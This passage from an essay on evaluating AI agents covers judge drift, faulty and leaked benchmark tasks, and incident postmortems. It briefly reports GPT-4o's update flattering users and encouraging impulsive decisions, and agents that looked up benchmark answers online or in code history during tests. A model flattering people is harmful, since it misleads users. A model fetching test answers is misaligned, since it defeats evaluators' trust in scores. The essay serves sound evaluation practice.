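Other studies did not find that judges favor their own model family. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, while Sonnet 5 gave Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human ones and also found no family effect. A detailed rubric may help by leaving the judge less to decide, but Pombal and colleagues found bias even with objective criteria, so the shop can't rely on a rubric alone. It can choose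 a judge from a family that neither version of the agent belongs to, and still check the judge on answers from both versions.

### When the judge itself changes

An LLM judge is usually a rented model too, and it can change without warning. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports an apparent case. An agent chose among 11 prompt styles and gave more weight to those whose answers a GPT-4o judge preferred. Liu measured how much practice on one kind of task changed the weights the agent then learned on another. An effect above 0.5 counts as strong. In May 2026 the effect averaged 1.176 over eight repeats. In June, eight repeats with the same dated model name, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, all gave exactly zero. Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation.

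A fault in the test program, or at the company that relayed the requests, seems more likely than a temporary change at OpenAI. Liu's baseline shows that even a judge that picked winners at random would move the weights. Eight results of exactly zero therefore suggest that the weights never moved, perhaps because the calls failed or the program couldn't read the verdicts. Liu used a reseller instead of OpenAI's service, and the strong effect came back on June 27 through a different reseller. Liu also excluded zeros from another GPT-4o run as a "data artifact". A change at OpenAI remains possible, but the study doesn't establish one.

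In a more convincing example from *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge regraded 150 answers a day later and moved 24 of the 75 it had labelled "endorse" to other labels. It moved none the other way, which is hard to explain by chance. The researchers hadn't yet pinned the software that called the judge. A Claude judge's decisions about "endorse" matched its earlier ones 95.3% of the time.

A change to the judge's prompt can matter as much as a new model. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that a longer prompt cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 99.6% to 82.3%, while Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy changed by no more than a point.

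*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes a changed judge from a changed agent by having the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of old, human-labelled outputs. The agent can't affect those outputs, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. Small changes take many labels to detect. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, 50 labelled outputs revealed the change in 7% of simulated runs. With 200 outputs, regraded more often, detection rose to 100% on one dataset and 83% on another. On the first dataset, an ordinary significance test repeated after every result raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, the same problem as stopping a test early.

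This method detects a judge that changes over time, but not a consistent judge that misgrades a new model's outputs, because the fixed set of old outputs includes none from that model. The shop therefore needs fresh labels as well as the fixed set.

### Replacing a judge

Eventually the provider will withdraw the judge's model as well. The shop should avoid replacing the judge and the agent's model on the same day, and should make the switch while it can still run the old judge:

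1. Collect stored outputs from every agent version whose scores it still wants to compare, including plenty of failures.
2. Have people label them without seeing the model's name or either judge's verdict. Existing labels will do for outputs that already have them.
3. Grade every output with both judges.
4. Calculate each judge's true-positive and false-positive rates separately for each agent version.
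5. Record the new judge's model version and prompt, and publish both sets of scores with the date of the change.

Similar average scores don't make the two Gemini judges interchangeable. In Li's comparison, their averages differed by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they gave exactly the same score to only 63–84% of items, depending on the quality they were rating.

Suppose the old judge passes 80% of the current agent's outputs and the new judge passes 84% of the same outputs. If the next version of the agent scores 86% with the new judge, the measured gain is 2 points, not 6. A chart of the agent's scores should end the old line at 80% and start a new one at 84%. The earlier scores should not all be raised by 4 points to join the lines, because the gap between the judges may have been different for earlier models. The release gate also needs a new limit, since a score of 85% from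 the new judge is not equivalent to 85% from the old one.

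## How long does a test set stay valid?

A sound grader can still fail a good run if the task is out of date. Suppose the shop raises its refund limit from 100 dollars to 200. The test with the 150-dollar lamp still requires the agent to pass the case to a person, so it now fails every agent that follows the new policy.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, call the build-up of defects in a test set "benchmark maintenance debt". They studied Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that people and language models had reviewed and attacked before its release. Within months, it had more than 50 open defect reports from users, and an audit found 28 tasks that needed repair. Some tasks are wrong from the start, and others become invalid later because models have seen them in training, they have become too easy, or their environment has changed.

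### Wrong tasks and answer keys

The airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark in the Princeton study, originally had 50 tasks. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checked them against the airline's written policy. The policy allows compensation for a delayed flight only if the customer changes or cancels the booking. In one task the customer wanted neither, but the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Other instructions had the simulated customer pay with "the credit card" when two cards were on file, and the grader accepted only one.

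Princeton University lists *SABER* among its references and counts 24 of the 50 tasks as faulty. In a separate audit, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found 25 faulty tasks (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, 2026). Nine contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Cuadron and colleagues also judged 31 instructions too vague. The counts probably differ because reviewers disagree about how much vagueness an agent should be able to handle.

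Cuadron and colleagues then corrected the tasks and ran three models on both versions, averaging three runs:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. The original 6-point spread could easily be due to chance on 50 tasks, so the faults mostly hid differences between the models. A company choosing from the original scores would have thought the three models were about equally good.

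Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks instead of repairing them, which cut the test from 50 tasks to 25. Across 13 models, the average pass^5 (the share of tasks an agent passes in all five attempts) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Both figures equal about ten tasks, so the agents had passed almost none of the removed tasks consistently. Faulty tasks would produce that result, but so would very hard ones, and the search for faulty tasks had started from those that nearly every agent failed. The conclusion that the removed tasks were faulty therefore depends on the researchers' manual check of each task.

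Their search used two warning signs that any team can check for. One is a task on which all agents together succeed less than 5% of the time. The other is a task that stronger agents fail more often than weaker ones, which can happen when the stronger agents follow a policy that the answer key contradicts.

Errors on this scale also occur outside customer service. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examined a random sample of 100 examples from BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries. The researchers corrected 48 of them, including the reference query in 41. Because the sample was random, the share of examples needing correction in the whole set is probably between 38% and 58%.

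Broken tasks account for a larger share of failures as the agent improves. If 2% of tasks are impossible and the agent succeeds at 99% of the rest, it will fail about 3% of the suite, and two-thirds of those failures will come from the impossible tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, gives sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason it doesn't report results at 99% reliability.

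*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) provides a three-part checklist. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent succeeded. The third part covers what the benchmark's makers report. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist. Each task came from a published result that a person had reproduced, the agent had no access to the held-out data, and a separate agent computed the score. The paper reports the variation between runs. The checklist also exposed a gap, the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

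Repairing a task means deciding whether to change the instructions or the test. Under Buchanan and colleagues' rule, the test must accept any solution that satisfies the task as written and reject all others. One Terminal-Bench task asked for a faster database query, but its test also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention. The repair added that requirement to the instructions.

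After all the repairs, the scores of 19 agents changed by up to 12 percentage points and some agents moved three places, though the overall ranking stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Some repairs made a task stricter, and the two weakest agents scored lower afterwards. If an audit only raises scores, the auditors probably checked only failures.

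### Tasks seen in training

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software faults that Bjarnason and colleagues used to study randomness, comes from public code. OpenAI helped create it in 2024, with three experts reviewing each problem. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The company had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

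- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation, such as a function name that the description never gave.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

Since OpenAI picked tasks that a model struggled with, 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, so the rate for all 500 is at least 16%.

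Having seen the answers helps a model more when the tests are faulty. If a test has a hidden requirement, a model can pass by guessing the requirement or remembering it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that the parameter had appeared in a later release of the software.

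OpenAI tested for contamination, meaning test material in a model's training data, by giving GPT-5 each task's description, tests and human-written fix. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for details of the task. When a model produced many details, a judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't included too much of the information in its prompts. All three models reproduced the fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks.

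This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say how many or estimate how much this raised their scores. Still, the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and even modest inflation would make a gain that small hard to interpret.

It is hard to make a trained model forget a test, so the solution is to replace the tasks. OpenAI moved to SWE-bench Pro, where the same probe found fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI also recommends password-protecting published test files and marking them with canary strings, which are unique text that lets developers filter the files out of training data.

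Some agents find the answers during the test. Kirgis and colleagues list web-browsing agents that went to the benchmark's dataset online and coding agents that read later versions of the code in the project's history.

The shop's tests are private, so a model is less likely to have trained on them. But a developer can still leak a test to the agent by copying a failed test into the prompt as a worked example. That test then no longer shows how the agent handles a new case, and the shop should replace it.

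### Tasks that have become too easy

METR measures a model by its time horizon, the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model passed so much of the suite that few tasks were left to measure the limit of its ability. Benchmark makers call such a test saturated. Signs of saturation include an interval that widens from one model to the next and several models scoring near the maximum.

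METR responded with harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, describes some tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and others that are more open-ended. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

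Models have room to improve on such tasks, but the tasks are harder to score. A person has to judge whether a proposed evaluation is useful. Estimates of how long people take on long tasks are also less certain because, according to Cotra, METR more often has to estimate these times instead of timing people.

Terminal-Bench deals with saturation by replacing tasks gradually. It counts a task as saturated when every latest-generation model solves it in all five of five attempts. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, two because they were saturated, two because their solutions had become public, two because models refused to do them, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports that 66 of the 74 tasks remain.

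That rule suits a capability suite but not a regression suite, where it would remove the identity-check test as soon as every current model passed.

### A changed test environment

In 12 of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks that needed repair, something outside the benchmark had changed after its release, such as a software package, a public service or a web page. Sometimes only the date changes. Princeton University excluded airline tasks whose requested actions were impossible because the dates had passed. The shop could have the same problem if a test order was delivered on November 1 and has a 30-day refund period. Unless the test environment has a fixed clock, the correct result changes from a refund in November to a refusal in December.

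The most dependable way to detect such changes is to rerun each task's known correct solution, called the reference solution. Every external change that Buchanan and colleagues found had broken it. Cheap language models often disagreed about which tasks had this kind of defect (kappa 0.21 to 0.41). Removing the outside dependency repairs the task, and where that isn't possible, the dependency's version can be pinned.

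Computing resources can change a score without breaking anything. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same harness and tasks. At the strictest setting, the system killed a run as soon as it exceeded the memory or other resources listed for the task. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts at that setting, 2.1% with three times the listed resources, and 0.5% with no cap.

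The agent's success rate was 6 points higher with no resource cap than at the strictest setting. It hardly changed as the limit rose to three times the listed resources, because most of the killed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the agent could solve tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out. On a statistics task, for instance, some models begin by installing large software packages, which uses up a small memory allowance before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed under tight or loose limits.

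SWE-bench needs less memory, and increasing the memory fivefold raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the test setups match.

Time limits had a larger effect in Buchanan and colleagues' runs, where more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time. With GPT-5.4, one harness led another by about 20 points at the standard limit, but the gap closed when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Most of the difference between the harnesses was in speed.

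Neither limit is correct in general. A customer won't wait eight hours for a refund, so the shop could reasonably fail an agent that takes more than two minutes. It should base the limit on how long customers will wait and apply it to both versions. Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day and suspects that traffic on the model's servers is the cause, though it hasn't measured the effect. The shop can guard against this by alternating runs of the old and new versions instead of testing one on Monday and the other on Friday.

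For resource limits, Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system kills the run. The two limits should be far enough apart to allow brief spikes in resource use, but close enough that scores are about the same at both. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the guaranteed amount met both conditions. Some tasks won't run properly on a different system. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 of 500 tasks that Epoch could validate on its own infrastructure.

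### A fixed set or a fresh one

If the shop never changes its tasks, it can compare this year's score with last year's, but the tasks go out of date in all the ways above. New tasks fit its current policy and agent, but their scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. If the score was 80% on the old tasks and is 70% on the new ones, the agent may have become worse, or the new tasks may be harder.

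When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it judged the better tasks "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated" (METR, 2026). Such a change is easier to accept when measuring a trend over several years than when applying a release gate with a 3-point margin.

Buchanan and colleagues point out that partial solutions have their own drawbacks. Freezing the environment makes results repeatable but less representative of current conditions. Dropping doubtful tasks means the test set covers fewer situations. Adding new tasks keeps some of the set unseen but doesn't fix old tasks that have broken.

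### Linking two editions with anchor tasks

Anchor tasks, which stay unchanged from one edition to the next, offer a way to compare scores across editions. Suppose model A ran on the old edition and model B on the new one, and both ran on the anchors:

| Model | Old edition | Anchors | New edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | not run |
| B | not run | 85% | 70% |

On the main scores, B looks 10 points worse. On the anchors, where the tasks are the same, it is 10 points better. To estimate how A would have done on the new edition, the shop needs a model of how ability and difficulty produce a score. The one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $b$:

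$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b$$

The quantity on the right is the log-odds of passing. If all the anchors are equally hard, their difficulty cancels when the shop subtracts A's log-odds from B's:

$$\theta_B-\theta_A = \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}-\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 1.735-1.099 = 0.636$$

B's log-odds on the new edition are $\ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.847$. A's should be 0.636 lower, at 0.211, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 55%, compared with B's 70%. This estimate doesn't use A's 80% on the old edition, but comparing the two shows that the new edition is harder. The same method gives B about 88% on the old edition.

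The estimate is fragile. The first problem is sample size. The standard error of the ability gap, with $n$ anchor runs per model, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n\times0.75\times0.25}+\frac{1}{n\times0.85\times0.15}}$$

With 40 anchors run once each, that is 0.57, and the 95% interval for A's score on the new edition runs from 29% to 79%. With 400 anchors, the interval runs from 46% to 64%. Neither range accounts for the uncertainty in B's 70%. A few anchors are therefore nearly useless for estimating A's score on the new edition.

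Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose B passes half of the new edition's tasks 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, which still averages 70%. Subtracting 0.636 from the log-odds of each half gives A 91% and 30%, an average of 61% instead of 55%. Uneven difficulty among the anchor tasks can instead lower the estimate. If half of the anchors are so easy that both models always pass, A must have passed 50% of the rest and B 70%. The ability gap is then 0.85 instead of 0.636, which lowers A's estimate to 50%. A team with enough data can avoid both errors by estimating each task's difficulty separately.

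The model also assumes a single kind of ability. If the anchors are simple refunds and the new edition is mostly gift-card disputes, an improvement on the anchors may not carry over to the new edition. The anchors should therefore contain the same mix of cases as the rest of the suite. Both AI models must also run on the anchors with the same harness, grader and limits.

Anchors are the oldest tasks in the suite, so they are the most likely to have leaked. If B had seen them in training and would otherwise have scored 75%, A and B would be equally able, A would also score about 70% on the new edition, and there would have been no real progress. Anchors can also become too easy. If B passes every anchor, its log-odds are infinite and the method can't be used. A task that a model passes 98% of the time provides only about a thirteenth as much information about ability as one it passes half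 the time, so the best anchors for this purpose are of medium difficulty.

METR's time horizon can put tasks from different editions on a common scale without anchors. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a logistic curve of a model's success rate against the logarithm of the time each task takes a person. Placing a new task on the scale therefore requires only its human completion time. But this assumes that tasks that take people the same time are about equally hard for a model, which may not be true for every kind of work. Human time would be a poor scale for the shop, because refusing a 150-dollar refund takes a person no longer than granting a 60-dollar one.

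### Private, renewed and generated tasks

Keeping tasks private is the most direct way to keep them out of training data, though the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Models could recite parts of a public benchmark, and they can't memorise tasks they have never seen. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, as in its GDPval benchmark, where trained reviewers grade the results. It describes the approach as resource-intensive and doesn't report a comparison of public and private versions of the same test.

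Keeping a test set secret also prevents outsiders from finding its errors. Audits and public reports had identified 16 of the defective Terminal-Bench tasks before Buchanan and colleagues' workflow found the others. A company with a private suite has to do that checking itself.

Renewing a test set regularly limits how long any task is exposed. Two public benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and LiveBench, continually add new problems for this reason. But new tasks stay unseen only for a while. Terminal-Bench, for example, removed two tasks because their solutions were public. Each new task also needs the same review as the original ones. Renewal probably suits the shop best when the new tasks come from recent failures, because these also keep the test set close to what customers are asking.

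A team can also have software generate tasks. The simplest generators change the name, order number and price in an existing task. This catches an agent that has memorised an answer, but the copies repeat any fault in the original and add few new situations. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) measures a benchmark's coverage by the sequence of tools used in each correct solution and ignores the wording, so fifty broken-vase refunds for different customers count as one task.

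Some generators write a whole test suite from the agent's policy. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) had a language model write 90 airline scenarios covering 30 requirements, then created seven defective versions of the agent. A defect counted as detected if the pass rate fell by more than 10 points and the drop was statistically clear. The generated suite detected one defective version, which transferred every customer to a person, while the benchmark's 50 hand-written tasks detected none.

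Much of this failure was predictable from the arithmetic. If only $b$ of a suite's $N$ tasks both depend on a feature and pass before the damage, breaking the feature can lower the score by at most $b/N$. Three of the hand-written tasks that needed the booking-cancellation tool passed at first, so removing the tool could lower the score by at most 6 points. All three failed once the tool was removed, but chance changes on other tasks raised the total from 25 passes to 27, even though the agent could no longer cancel a booking.

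Yadav found that the pass rate on the 12 generated scenarios involving cancellation had fallen by 67 percentage points. A team should therefore report results for each requirement as well as the average. Yadav decided to analyse these scenarios separately after seeing the first results, and ran each scenario only once. Reruns of the hand-written cancellation tasks showed that two of the three original passes were due to luck, though the damaged agent still never passed.

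The generator also wrote no scenario for one rule that Yadav deleted from the policy, on cancellation within 24 hours. Because each generated scenario records the requirement it tests, a team could have spotted the gap beforehand. Varying the scenarios helped somewhat. Suites of 30 straightforward requests detected nothing, while in 5 of 20 random draws, mixed suites of the same size detected the agent that always escalated.

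This small trial used one cheap model as the agent, simulated customer and judge, so it doesn't show how good generated suites are in general. It does suggest using a generator to draft tasks for requirements that have none, and having a person check each draft. One reason to keep that check is that METR's staff rejected every evaluation that models designed for them.

### Upkeep for a company's own suite

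The shop needs to know which old results are still usable after each change to the suite. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a numbering scheme for this, which the shop could adapt:

| What changed | Example at the shop | Part of the version number that rises | Old results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, prompts, tools, data or resource limits | The refund limit rises to 200 dollars | First | Run the agents again |
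| Graders only | A check now accepts a second correct outcome | Second | Regrade the stored outputs |
| Notes, or repairs that don't affect the agent's run or its grade | Someone clarifies a task's description | Third | Keep them |

Each task also needs a short history of what changed and why. Buchanan and colleagues recommend tying each release to a digital fingerprint of every task, so that nobody can change a task unnoticed.

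A person should approve repairs. The audit software that Buchanan and colleagues built could propose changes but not make them. It flagged 71% of the 28 tasks that were eventually repaired, and 57% of its flags were for tasks in that group. On 34 tasks from another collection, 12 of its 14 flags were right, but it missed a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers. Software like this can shorten the list of tasks a person has to read, but tasks it doesn't flag may still be faulty.

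The shop should review any task that every model fails, and any that a stronger model fails more often than a weaker one, before blaming the agents. The reviewer can start by running the reference solution, then check whether the task matches the current policy and whether someone could pass by following the instructions alone. A sound task should stay in the test set, however low the scores. Deleting hard tasks because no agent can do them would raise the pass rate and hide which work still needs a person.

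The reasons for retiring a task should be just as definite. A task should leave the suite when the policy it is based on no longer exists, when its answer has leaked, or when nobody can repair it. A task that every model passes should move to the regression suite, where it can be run less often if cost is a problem.

Removing tasks changes the average score even if the agent stays the same. If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks and the shop retires ten that it always passed, the score falls to 70 of 90, or 78%. The shop should recalculate earlier scores on the remaining tasks, which it can do only if it kept each task's result and not just the total.

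For each run, it should also keep the full trace, the final state of the test database, the resource limits and the grader's verdict. A new grader can then score the saved runs of a model that the provider has withdrawn. The trace alone may not be enough, because a check on the payments table needs the table as the agent left it.

Stored outputs can't help when the task changes, because the old model never attempted the new version. The shop can avoid much of the trouble with anchors by finishing the new edition and running the old model on all of it before that model's shutdown date. Sixty days' notice usually leaves enough time, and a direct measurement of A on the new edition is more useful than an estimate of 55% that could be as low as 29% or as high as 79%.

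## Do tests before release predict behaviour in use?

The shop can do all this upkeep and still misjudge its agent, because its tests use invented customers and a copy of the payment system. The best public evidence on how well tests predict real use comes from model developers, some of whom have published accounts of faults their own tests missed. An older dispute about GPT-4 shows one kind of change to look for.

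### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In mid-2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. The paper compared the model's March and June versions on several kinds of task, including 50 recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs and checks the results. The prompt asked for code only. LeetCode accepted 52% of the March version's answers and 10% of the June version's.

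The June version had put quote marks around its code that tell a chat window to display text as code, but LeetCode tried to run them as part of the program. Critics replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the researchers had marked code as failing because of this formatting, without checking whether the code itself was correct. For a revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and tested the code again. The March version still passed 52%, and the June version now passed 70%. With only 50 problems, June's lead over March could be luck, but the original fall from 26 accepted answers to 5 was too large to be luck.

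The critics distinguish what a model can do from what it does given a particular prompt. A model gets most of its abilities from its long initial training, which developers don't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it can change the model's behaviour without changing those abilities. A program depends on the behaviour, so if the refund agent's new model writes "60 dollars" where the payment tool expects "60", every refund will fail, even if the model's decisions are all correct.

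The same kind of change can also make a program work better. Chen and colleagues tested an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, using a harness that accepted replies only in a set format. The agent's final answers matched the correct ones 1.2% of the time with the March version of GPT-4 and 37.8% of the time with the June version. In at least one case the March version had found the right answer, but the harness couldn't parse it.

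The two sides also disagreed about arithmetic. The original paper tested whether the model could identify prime numbers, but it used only primes. The critics tried 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". The revised paper used equal numbers of primes and non-primes and still reported a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%. The results may differ because the critics left out numbers with a small factor, such as 16,450, which even a model that mostly guesses can classify correctly.

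The study that found the fall in working code compared two dated versions, and a developer could choose either, although Chishti and colleagues cite the fall as a change that happened "without any version change". A company that had pinned the March version would have had the problem only when it upgraded, and a handful of test runs would have revealed it. The company couldn't have delayed the upgrade for long, because OpenAI kept such versions for only a few months at the time.

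### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Pinning a version wouldn't have helped in August 2025, when users of several Claude models got worse answers although the models themselves hadn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models:

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | From September 4 |
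| A wrong setting sometimes favoured very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| A compiler fault sometimes dropped the most likely token | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 to 12 |

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also try out new versions and release them to a small group first. These checks missed the faults. Users started complaining in early August, but the company couldn't distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback until late in the month, when it began to investigate.

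Anthropic's evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so an agent could go wrong at one step and still pass the task. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, too few for an ordinary test suite to detect. If each task takes one request, the model normally passes 90% of tasks, and every misrouted request fails, the fault would lower the pass rate by only 0.7 percentage points. Detecting that drop with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate would take about 30,000 runs on each version.

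The fault harmed some users much more than average, because once a request reached the wrong server, that user's later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The fault also grew after release, in a way that no test of a new model before then could have caught. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers raised the share of misrouted requests to 16% in the worst hour.

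Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and added a test for unexpected characters. A narrow check like this can be far more sensitive than a pass rate. If a fault puts Thai characters into 0.5% of English answers and the model never produces them otherwise, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one affected answer, while the pass rate would hardly change.

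### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

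The stored tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but no release test measured it. The company chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

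The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test might only have made the company more confident, because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like models that agree with them. Judging a refund agent by ratings or complaints would similarly favour overpaying.

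The case supports Reibman's argument for taste, since the expert testers noticed something that the numbers did not show. But it also supports keeping a written list of requirements and checking that each has a test. OpenAI acted on both lessons by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block a release over poor behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

### Lost quality in coding agents

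In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes, all of them to the harness, its settings or its prompt:

| Change | In use | What the tests showed | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly lower quality, much shorter waits | User reports |
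| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour | March 26 to April 10 | No fault found | User reports, then over a week of investigation |
| Prompt limited the length of replies | April 16 to 20 | No regression in several weeks of testing | A broader set of evaluations |

The tests detected the effect of lower reasoning effort, but they couldn't show whether users would accept slightly worse work in exchange for shorter waits. Most users who complained would not. Changing the effort setting can alter how an agent works as well as how long it thinks. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), GPT-5.5 took an average of 24.2 actions per task at medium effort and 43.4 at the highest setting, with the same harness. Anthropic's change in effort was smaller and involved a different model, but a team comparing two versions still has to record the effort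 setting.

Old reasoning was supposed to be deleted once, when a user came back to an idle session. Because of a bug, it was deleted again at every later turn, so the model continued the job without the reasons for its earlier choices. The change passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Tests whose tasks never pause for an hour can't trigger such a fault. The shop could miss a similar one if its simulated customers always answer at once, since real customers may reply the next morning.

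With the prompt change, Anthropic instructed the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. After the complaints, Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a wider range of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. That evaluation could detect the fault, but the team hadn't included it in its tests before release.

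Companies that built on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's ready-made harness, were exposed to all three problems, but those that called the models directly from their own harness were not.

The harness needs pinning as well as the model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of the coding harness Qwen Code with one unchanged model. Success on 50 software faults didn't improve significantly, though 50 tasks are too few to rule out a modest gain, and later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. More clearly, the project's automated checks had passed every harmful change the researchers documented. Those checks tested the harness as ordinary software and didn't measure how well the agent worked, so this result doesn't count against agent evaluations.

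User complaints don't always lead to one clear cause. OpenAI had a team investigate complaints that its coding agent, Codex, had declined. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several problems but no single large fault. Results were slightly worse on some older hardware, and accuracy was lower in long sessions where the harness had repeatedly replaced the conversation with a summary. A bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

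In that investigation, the team used stored tests to rule out causes. It reran evaluations on each type of hardware and on every release from version 0.40 onward, and concluded that two months of prompt changes hadn't caused a regression. User reports helped the team decide where to look, especially after a new feedback command linked each report to the hardware that had handled the request.

### What published incidents leave out

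These accounts make testing look worse than it is. Suppose a developer makes 50 harmful changes in a year and its tests catch 45 of them. The developer probably won't publish anything about those 45, but it may report on two of the five that reached users. Someone who reads only the reports will conclude that the tests always fail.

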